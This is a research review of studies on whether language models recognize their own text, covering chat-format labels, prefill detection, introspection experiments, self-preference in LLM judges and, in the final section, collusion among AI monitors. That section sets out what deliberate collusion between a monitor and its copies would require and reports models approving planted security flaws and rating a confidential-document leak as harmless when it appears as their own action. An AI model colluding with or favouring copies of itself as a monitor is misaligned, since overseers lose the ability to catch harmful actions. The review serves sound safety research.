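In an ordinary conversation, a model doesn't need to recognize its own style to tell which turns are its own, because the chat format labels them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the effect of this label separately from authorship. They placed the same neutral descriptions, none of which the models had generated, in the Assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system message that sets up a conversation. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the Assistant's version were distinct from those for the other two versions, which were similar to each other. When asked who had written the message, seven models answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for the Assistant's version. All seven were among the 13 with distinct activations. If the activations and the answers were unrelated, the probability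 of such an overlap would be 0.004.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which the Assistant's and the user's versions differed most, and replaced one version's values along those directions with the other's. Giving the Assistant's version the user's values cut the rate of "you" to at most 0.07 in every case. The opposite edit made every model claim some of the user's messages, though in one case it closed only 9% of the gap. The models still answered questions about the content correctly, so the edits hadn't damaged their reading.

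The mark can depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier replies. When the researchers left out this block, the probability of "you" for the model's own turns fell from 0.79 to 0.10 with reasoning turned off. The study shows how a model uses the label it receives. If someone else has written part of the model's turn, the label is wrong, and the model needs other evidence to notice.

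### Checking a reply against an earlier intention

A model may be able to tell that text is its own partly from what it was about to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Across 50 attempts at each request, the chat model's most common topic came up much more often than the base model's did, so the chat model seems largely to settle on a topic before it starts writing. When they inserted an opening about a different topic, such as haggis, the chat model's entropy stayed higher for the rest of the reply.

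They also told Llama that someone might have inserted the beginning of its reply, and asked it whether this had happened. As a model reads, it stores vectors for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored vectors for the open request with those for a request to describe haggis. Before the change, Llama gave the verdict that its opening was inserted a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterward, the probability was below 0.01 for four of the five topics they tested and 0.16 for the fifth. In the other direction, they made Llama wrongly report an insertion for all eight topics they tried.

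The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its reply and was about to analyze it. The model therefore seems to compare the request with the reply only when a verdict requires it. The researchers also split the effect of the replacement into a part along the entropy and surprise directions and a remainder. The remainder alone reproduced the full effect, while the part along those directions changed nothing. These reports thus rely on a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy on the model's own text.

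This conclusion applies to reports about inserted openings. When the text is a summary from an earlier conversation, the model has no stored intention to check, and G. found that an entropy direction does affect its answer. The stored vectors also represent the request, so Llama may have accepted the haggis opening because altering them made the request look like one for haggis, without using any plan of its own.

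*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) came closer to isolating the role of intention. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test and added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding a vector for a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector after the reply. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the inserted word.

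The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. In a related experiment, Lindsey added a concept to Opus 4.1's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Detection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, where the intervention on intended words had no effect, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that noticing an injected concept and naming it also rely on separate circuits. Lindsey stresses that all these abilities are unreliable.

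### How often models notice inserted text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) measured how well models recognize prefills. They started with questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that the model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted an argument for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Later, they asked the model whether any of the text was not its own.

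Claude Opus 4.5 caught only about 9% to 35% of inserted arguments against its usual preference, depending on where the text was. It never flagged an untouched conversation, so its balanced accuracy was 55% to 68%. The model had to answer without reasoning, and the result depended strongly on the wording of the question. With the most helpful prompt, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

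In 32% to 40% of trials, Opus 4.5 also either returned to its usual preference without reporting an insertion or reported one and followed it anyway. Reporting an insertion and resisting it seem to depend on different cues. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rewritten it, but the rewriting had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended more on whether the reasoning argued against the model's preference. A change of position is therefore poor evidence that a model has recognized inserted text.

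In longer transcripts, other cues distorted the answers. When earlier turns described harmful actions, Opus 4.5 denied authorship of 88% of the inserted transcripts. Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5's own misconduct, so they couldn't tell how often it would deny writing those too. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful attempts. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and removing them substantially changed how often it denied authorship.

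The cleanest comparison used the same conversations with and without a replaced turn. Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling them apart, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned that a turn was foreign, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Some models can therefore detect a foreign turn, and a model that doesn't mention one may still be able to detect it.

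### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Zhou and colleagues showed three models with about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' yes-or-no answers were right 39%, 49% and 49% of the time, while a classifier that used their last-layer activations was right 83%, 66% and 88% of the time. Unlike the models, the classifier had labeled examples to learn from. For two of the three models, it was most accurate at telling the model's texts from human writing. For one of these, Qwen3-8B, it was right 99.5% of the time when the other texts were by people and 65.7% when they were by Llama.

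Zhou and colleagues argue that information about whether the model wrote a text disappears when the model turns its last activations into word probabilities. This is doubtful, because the model computes scores for many thousands of possible tokens from only a few thousand activations, so most of the information should be recoverable from the scores. A likelier problem is that the scores for "Yes" and "No" don't depend on this information in the right way.

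Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, which is an easier question than self-recognition. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't, and they often leaned more toward "AI" for the human texts than for the AI ones. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this reversal, because it would affect all the texts alike.

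Post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock copied activations between checkpoints to find where it took effect. From the middle layers onward, copying the activations for the words after the text transferred the change, while copying those for the text itself didn't. The models still represented the text in much the same way but used that representation differently when they answered.

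A different prompt can make some of this information easier to bring out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that anything had happened, although its activations contained clear signs of the injection. Those signs weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

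Training can also improve or worsen the answers. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, where it now tended to treat the human messages as the AI ones.

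## Whether self-recognition causes self-preference

When a language model judges a set of answers that includes its own, it often picks its own. One explanation is that it recognizes the answer as its own and scores it higher for that reason. This kind of recognition doesn't require the judge to be able to report who wrote the text, so models' poor answers to explicit questions about authorship don't rule out the explanation. But a judge might also favor its own answer because the answer is better, because the wording is familiar, or because it agrees with the content. In those cases, authorship itself wouldn't affect the score, so hiding it wouldn't remove the bias.

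### The summarization experiments of 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that self-recognition causes self-preference and tested this on news summaries. They took 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize the articles too. They then showed each model its own summary of an article with one by a person or another model. They asked it which summary it preferred and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written.

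The researchers scored each comparison by the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the two texts. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4's verdict in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

In a second format, the model saw one summary at a time and either rated it from 1 to 5 or said whether it had written it. Panickssery and colleagues converted these results to the same scale. If a model rates its own summary 4 and another summary 3, its preference score is 4/7, or 0.57. In both formats, 0.5 means no preference or no recognition.

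Without extra training, only GPT-4 clearly recognized its own summaries in the paired format. Its recognition scores were 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, and its preference scores were 0.71 and 0.91. The other two models had recognition scores between 0.48 and 0.54.

Three models are too few to establish a relation between self-recognition and self-preference, so the researchers used training to change how well models recognize their own text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 articles to pick their own summary from a pair, then tested the models on the other 500. As controls, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

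| Training | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick own summary (XSUM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pick own summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick longer summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Across all the trained models, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. The models trained on the control tasks fell on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that the relation isn't a side effect of training for recognition.

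The last row suggests a more mundane explanation for part of the pattern. The two prompts are nearly the same, and both require the answer "1" or "2". A model that has learned to pick the longer summary may do so for either prompt, and this habit would make its recognition and preference scores match. Here both scores fell below 0.2, presumably because GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually the shorter ones. Training a model to pick its own summary could also create a habit that carries over from one prompt to the other.

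The single-summary format is a better test because a rating from 1 to 5 requires a different kind of answer. On XSUM, GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries over human ones rose from 0.53 to 0.75 after recognition training on XSUM, and to 0.66 after training on CNN/DailyMail. This is the study's best evidence that recognition causes self-preference. The preference over other models' summaries was much weaker, at 0.60 or below. Llama 2 was less consistent than GPT-3.5, and recognition training on XSUM lowered its paired recognition score on that dataset from 0.51 to 0.45.

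Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal claim without fully establishing it. They also had no independent measure of quality, so they argue indirectly that some of the preference was unjustified. Their evidence is that two models' preferences for their own work often added up to more than 1. Suppose GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries over GPT-3.5's is 0.8, and GPT-3.5's score for its own over GPT-4's is 0.4. If both applied the same standard, the scores would add up to 1 rather than 1.2, so at least one model must be favoring its own summaries. But two models with different standards, each writing to its own, would produce the same result without recognizing their own summaries.

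### Familiar wording, better answers and shared training

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in 2024 that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text whose wording they find predictable (cited in Chae, Kim and colleagues, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes the same tendency as using the probability of a text's words to measure its quality. A judge usually has the question or article in its prompt, which makes its own wording especially predictable to it. It would therefore favor its own text, but also anyone else's text that was equally predictable. Finding text predictable is different from recognizing it as one's own, since Llama 3's claims of authorship were only weakly related to perplexity.

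A judge may also be right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

Shared training is a third possible explanation. If one model learns from another's output, or both learn from the same data, the writer may produce the kind of text the judge prefers. A 2025 paper by Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem preference leakage. This explanation predicts that a judge will favor text from related models as well as its own. Recognition could have the same effect if the judge mistakes a related model's style for its own, so a preference for related models doesn't show which explanation is right.

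### Subtracting quality

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and A's answer is better on 70 of them and B's on 30. As judges, A picks its own answer 74 times and B picks its own 34 times. Each model picks itself on 4 more questions than it did better on (74 − 70 and 34 − 30), so the two are equally biased. A's self-preference looks much stronger from the raw counts because its answers are better more often.

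Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured bias in this way. In their model, the probability that a judge picks its own answer is σ(δ + b). Here δ is how much better its answer is, b is its bias, and σ is the standard squashing function that turns any number into a probability. The bias score is the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

over all questions. If the answers are equally good (δ = 0) and b is 0.4, the score is 0.60 − 0.50, or 10 percentage points. If the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3), the same b adds only 1.5 points. A judge that nearly always wins therefore has little room to show any bias.

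Three other language models voted on which answer was better. On 100 test pairs, this panel preferred the larger of two Llama models 66 times and human raters preferred it 63 times, though the panel and the raters agreed on only 74 of the pairs. Comparing judges' choices with the panel's changed the conclusion about some judges. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, but the panel picked Qwen's 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

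The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a bias score of 41.7 points when it judged its own outputs against those of Llama-3.1-70B. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased and make better judges.

But even after this subtraction, random errors in judging can make a weaker model look biased toward its own answers and a stronger model look biased against its own. For example, B might have no bias but pick the worse answer 20% of the time, whoever wrote it. It would then pick its own answer on 24 of the 30 questions where its answer is better and on 14 of the 70 where it is worse. The total is 38, eight more than the 30 it should pick. With the same error rate, A would pick its own answer 56 + 6 = 62 times, eight fewer than the 70 it should pick.

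Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, removed this effect with a further comparison. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. The measure is the average of

s(own, reference) − s(other, reference)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. A judge that merely guesses will vote for both kinds of bad answer equally often, so it scores zero.

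The researchers applied this to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative bias. The table shows results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on Chen and colleagues' general questions.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer |
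|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The correction reverses the conclusion about size. The smallest model was guessing, and among models with 7 billion parameters or more, the bias grows with size. We would expect this if recognition caused the bias and larger models recognized themselves better.

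The remaining 11.9 points don't prove that self-recognition causes self-preference, because two bad answers can contain different mistakes. A judge that made a mistake when writing an answer may well accept it again when grading, but it may reject another model's mistake because it would never make that one itself. The remaining preference could therefore come from the judge repeating its own errors rather than recognizing its own text.

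*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that long reasoning before the verdict reduced unjustified self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after correcting for the judge's general accuracy.

### Equally good answers and image captions

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) compared answers of equal quality instead of subtracting differences in quality afterward. Twenty models answered 100 general questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the resulting groupings agreed with those of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

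Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones by others. A vote counted only if the model chose the same answer in both orders. The bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it picks a designated answer in both orders when neither answer is its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

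Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general style preferences, but it probably doesn't. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so over many pairs ρ₀ should come to about half the judge's consistency rate. A judge that favors short answers and also writes them would pick its own nearly every time without recognizing it, and subtracting ρ₀ wouldn't correct for that. The negative scores are a problem for the simplest causal claim, because if Claude Sonnet 4.5 does recognize its own answers, recognition doesn't make it favor them.

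Yang and colleagues also reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% without hiding anything about authorship. Their judges compared the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall.

Results were more uniform when models judged image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 image-capable models caption 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without, for a total of 1.296 million scores. The researchers rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread, to allow for harsh and lenient judges. They then rescaled the scores each writer received across the judges in the same way, so 0 means that a judge scored a writer's captions at the average across judges, and a positive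 number means that it scored them higher.

Every model had a positive score for its own captions in both settings. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the highest possible value with 12 judges. The score measures how unusual a judge's rating is compared with the other judges' ratings, but not how many points the judge adds to its own captions. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own caption a perfect score even though the caption mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture.

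Some models also favored others from the same family. LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to two later LLaVA models, at 1.40 and 1.30. Four models based on Qwen gave one another 12 scores, nine of which were positive. Koyama and colleagues suspect that reused components and overlapping training data are the cause, which would fit the shared-training explanation. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favored each other, and the companies haven't published enough about their training to show why.

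Both studies show that some judges favor their own work even when other judges consider it no better. But neither study asked the judges who had written the work, so they can't show that recognition is the reason. They also suggest that combining judges with different biases can partly cancel those biases out. A weighted panel of five of the caption judges had an average bias score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone, and agreed with human ratings about as well.

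### Rewording the answers

If judges favor their own text because they recognize it, disguising the text should reduce the preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. The judge compared two answers, one correct and one incorrect, each consisting of a choice and a short explanation. The paper focused on harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

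In these cases, recognition and preference correlated at r = 0.63 across about 6,700 judgments from five models. Judges were much more likely to vote for a wrong answer if they identified it as their own in a separate conversation.

Another model then replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found no difference in quality over 500 examples, and the change affected judges much less when neither answer was theirs. The table shows the results for four more judges, in percent.

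| Judge | Recognition before | Recognition after | Correct verdicts in harmful cases before | Correct verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3 | 7.1 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0 | 65.9 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2 | 72.9 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2 | 42.8 | 60.6 | 63.9 |

Recognition fell and verdicts improved for all four judges, as we would expect if recognition causes self-preference. But the sizes of the two changes don't match. Mistral's verdicts improved the most, although it had hardly ever recognized its own answers even before the synonym swaps. This comparison is rough because the recognition figures seem to cover more cases than the verdicts. Familiarity explains the result equally well. A synonym replaces a word the judge chose with one it found less likely, which raises the perplexity of its own answer in particular. Mahbub and Feng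 took the idea of swapping synonyms from work on detectors like DetectGPT, which rely on this effect.

A test on computer code separates recognition from preference more clearly. A third model restyled the judge's faulty programs without changing what they did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own programs with GPT-3.5's, its share of correct verdicts rose from 23% to 55% after the restyling, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. Its preference for its own programs fell without any loss of explicit recognition, although the percentages imply only about 22 cases.

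Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased, even though a preference based on style should have disappeared once both answers were in the judge's own words. They attribute this to the judge falling back on content and choosing the answer it agreed with, both when asked which was correct and when asked which was its own.

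A common cause could explain the correlation of 0.63, even if neither self-recognition nor self-preference affects the other. In a harmful case, the judge has already answered incorrectly and probably still treats that answer as correct. This would make it more likely both to vote for the answer and to identify it as its own.

Belief doesn't fully explain the preference either. The researchers also combined each model's choice with the other's explanation. The three stronger judges accepted the other model's correct choice more often when it came with their own explanation. So these judges favored something about their own writing, even when it supported an answer they had originally rejected. It is still unclear whether they recognized the writing or merely found it familiar.

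Rewriting the answers also reduced the bias in Chen and colleagues' study. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in a more attractive style, the bias score of the base model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But that score includes the effect of random mistakes, and rewriting may have lowered it by narrowing the gap in quality between the answers. Chen and colleagues also trained two models from different companies on the same conversations, and both showed less self-preference than the companies' own chat versions. This fits the shared-training explanation, though the new data may have changed more than how similar the two models were.

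Disguising text can make a judge less accurate. Replacing two words with synonyms made six of Mahbub and Feng's nine judges more accurate over all cases, but it made DeepSeek-V3 2.8 points less accurate. A judge that becomes less likely to choose its own answers will also reject some correct ones.

### Changing the judge's activations

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) modified the judging model rather than the text. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers computed vectors from Llama's activations during biased and unbiased verdicts, to add while it was judging. These vectors were similar to the one that changed Llama 3's claims of authorship.

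The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. A good correction would change every unjustified vote and none of the others.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Difference of averages, authorship labeled | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Vector found by optimization | 97 | 47 | 50 |
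| Vector found by optimization, authorship labeled | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Further training on correct verdicts | 49 | 11 | 8 |

The vectors made from averages mostly turned votes for the judge's own summary into votes for the other one, whether or not the original vote was fair. This shows that the researchers could push the verdict away from the judge's own summary, but not that they had found a representation of undeserved favoritism. They also didn't measure whether the vectors changed recognition, so the experiment can't link recognition to favoritism. Ordinary further training corrected only half of the unjustified votes, but it did far less damage to the other votes.

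### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Labeling each summary with its source removes the need for recognition, so it tests the second step of the causal claim by itself. Panickssery and colleagues had already done this by adding the source in brackets after each summary. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped, so it favored the summaries labeled as its own. But on CNN/DailyMail its preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's barely changed on either dataset.

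Chae and colleagues designed a cleaner test in August 2026. They gave ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 200 ready-made sentences describing possible events, characters, settings and styles for a story. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful, and repeated this 30 times. The models wrote nothing, so their choices couldn't carry a writing style, but a simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

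All ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing its source. Seven gave their own selections a higher average, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But most other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. A second analysis of all ten judges, which let the bias vary by judge, found no significant self-preference on average.

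For the labeled test, the researchers matched each judge's own selections with others that it had scored about equally. They then described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The average scores were:

| Actual source | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
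| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and the actual source had almost no effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six of them gave higher scores to text labeled as their own and lower scores to text labeled as another model's.

This is good evidence that information about authorship can cause self-preference in current models. It's weaker evidence that judges work out authorship themselves when there is no label. Chae and colleagues also argue that the blind test counts against familiarity as the explanation, because each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But they didn't measure how predictable the selections were to each judge, and familiarity may have little effect when the selections are lists of sentences someone else wrote.

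In a second experiment with research proposals, "own" labels raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility by about 0.1. The judges may be applying expectations about language models' proposals, which can lower scores as well as raise them.

A model can also favor an identity that isn't its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to put one of two model names beside each word in a list of strongly positive and negative words. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o paired its own name with good words and its rivals' names with bad ones on at least 90% of the items. Through OpenAI's API, it showed no preference and even answered that it was Claude. This is probably because the website's hidden instructions include the model's name, which the API doesn't provide.

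The researchers then gave each model an identity in one line of instructions. The table shows how often each model's pairings favored its real name over a rival's, as a percentage.

| Comparison | No identity given | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over Gemini | 52.7 | 94.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o over Claude | 51.3 | 91.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash over GPT | – | 98.9 | 55.6 |
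| Gemini 2.0 Flash over Claude | – | 89.5 | 11.8 |

The models favored whichever identity they were assigned, even a made-up model called Kingo. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to cause this, since telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" didn't make it favor ChatGPT. The models could still have been playing a role. Lehr and colleagues tested this by also instructing them to be unbiased, but Gemini's preference didn't change. This was only a partial test, because the models still had their assigned identities. The researchers also report that assigned identities affected evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies.

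No model in the word task had text of its own to recognize, so this was self-preference without self-recognition. Researchers could apply the same method to unlabeled answers to help separate recognition from familiarity. They could tell GPT-4o that it is Claude and then have it judge answers by both models. If it favors text because it associates the style with the model it identifies as, its preference should shift to Claude's answers, provided it can tell the two styles apart. If it favors text because the wording is familiar, it should still prefer GPT-4o's answers.

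## What self-recognition means for collusion among AI monitors

Companies that run many AI agents can't review everything the agents do, so they often have a model check the work. The checker is frequently the same model as the agent. For example, a coding agent may write a change to a program and then review it. If a model is lenient toward its own work or its copies' work, harmful actions can get through even when every action is reviewed.

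A monitor could let a harmful action by a copy of itself pass because it is deliberately colluding with the copy, because it favors the copy without meaning to, or because it has the same blind spots and doesn't notice the harm. Only some of these reasons depend on self-recognition.

### What deliberate collusion would require

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) define collusion as undesired cooperation and summarize when economists expect it among firms. It is most likely when a few firms deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, all stand to gain, and can detect and punish any firm that stops cooperating. It is also more likely if newcomers can't easily enter the market and outside supervision is weak. Firms may collude explicitly, such as in secret meetings, or tacitly, by watching and matching each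 other's moves. Software can collude tacitly too. In a 2020 simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

A monitor that reviews one transcript in a new conversation meets few of these conditions. It doesn't remember past favors and can't punish a copy that reported it earlier. To collude deliberately, it would instead have to recognize the agent as a copy, share an aim with it that the developers don't have, and expect other copies to be just as lenient in return. It might expect this because copies have the same weights and so tend to make the same decisions. It would also have to believe that the case was real. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a scheming model keeps quiet when it infers that a harmful action came from another copy and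 isn't part of a test.

If a company always uses one model both to do the work and to monitor it, and the monitor knows this, the monitor can assume that every transcript comes from a copy, whatever its style. Style matters when the monitor reviews the work of several models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts come from copies, and the monitor recognizes 90 of them but also mistakes 90 of the other 900 for copies. Half of the transcripts it favored would then come from other models. The best models recognize the large laboratories' styles much better than those of individual recent models, so a monitor that relies on style could favor its own laboratory's models far more reliably than its exact copies.

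Unintended favoritism requires only that a model treat its own work differently. This could happen without a shared aim, an expectation of favors in return, or the ability to report who wrote the work. Shared blind spots don't require recognition. If a model fails to identify a certain command as dangerous, one copy may run it and another may approve it, even if neither recognizes the other.

### The same action in a different turn

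Khullar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of unintended favoritism. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions, varying where each action appeared in the conversation. In the baseline format, the action was in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it within one response. In the previous-turn format, the action was in one of the model's own earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating. They define self-attribution bias as rating an action as safer or more correct in the last two formats than in the baseline.

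They used four main datasets:

- **Code correctness.** The model wrote a patch for a software problem from the benchmark SWE-bench and rated how correct it was. The benchmark's own tests showed whether the patch worked.
- **Code risk.** Comments hidden in the code told the model to add a security flaw. The researchers kept the patches in which it had done so, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.
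- **Computer use.** The model rated the risk of actions in 200 ready-made scenarios, half of which involved phishing or scam emails.
- **Leaked documents.** The model managed a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential files to outsiders.

The table shows AUROCs for code correctness. Here, AUROC is the probability that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one.

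| Where the patch appeared | GPT-5 rating its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn, new conversation | 0.99 | – |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Earlier turn of the rater's own | 0.92 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 put about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order when it rated them in a new conversation, but 11 in 100 when it rated a patch in the same turn. The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. Adding two points to every rating would not have changed the order or the AUROC.

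GPT-5 was nearly perfect at spotting its own failing patches in a new conversation, so blind spots can't explain the drop. The wording of the request can't fully explain it either, since Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches accurately when they appeared in its own turn. Across many combinations of writer and rater, the bias was again strongest when a model rated its own patches, which suggests that Sonnet wasn't accurate just because it is less prone to the bias.

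Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own answers in some way. This recognition could be quite minimal, since the bias could come from models' lower uncertainty on their own text, without any representation of who wrote it. In this dataset, the bias appeared mostly when the model had written the patch and the patch was in its own turn.

The bias also affected security decisions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch with a planted flaw when it appeared as their own work. The ratio alone doesn't give the approval rate, which could have risen from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were a fifth to a tenth as common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to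 reason had no consistent effect on the bias.

Telling the model outright who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. The researchers left insecure patches in the user's turn and either said the model had written them, said another model had, or didn't name an author. A model's average ratings across these three conditions usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

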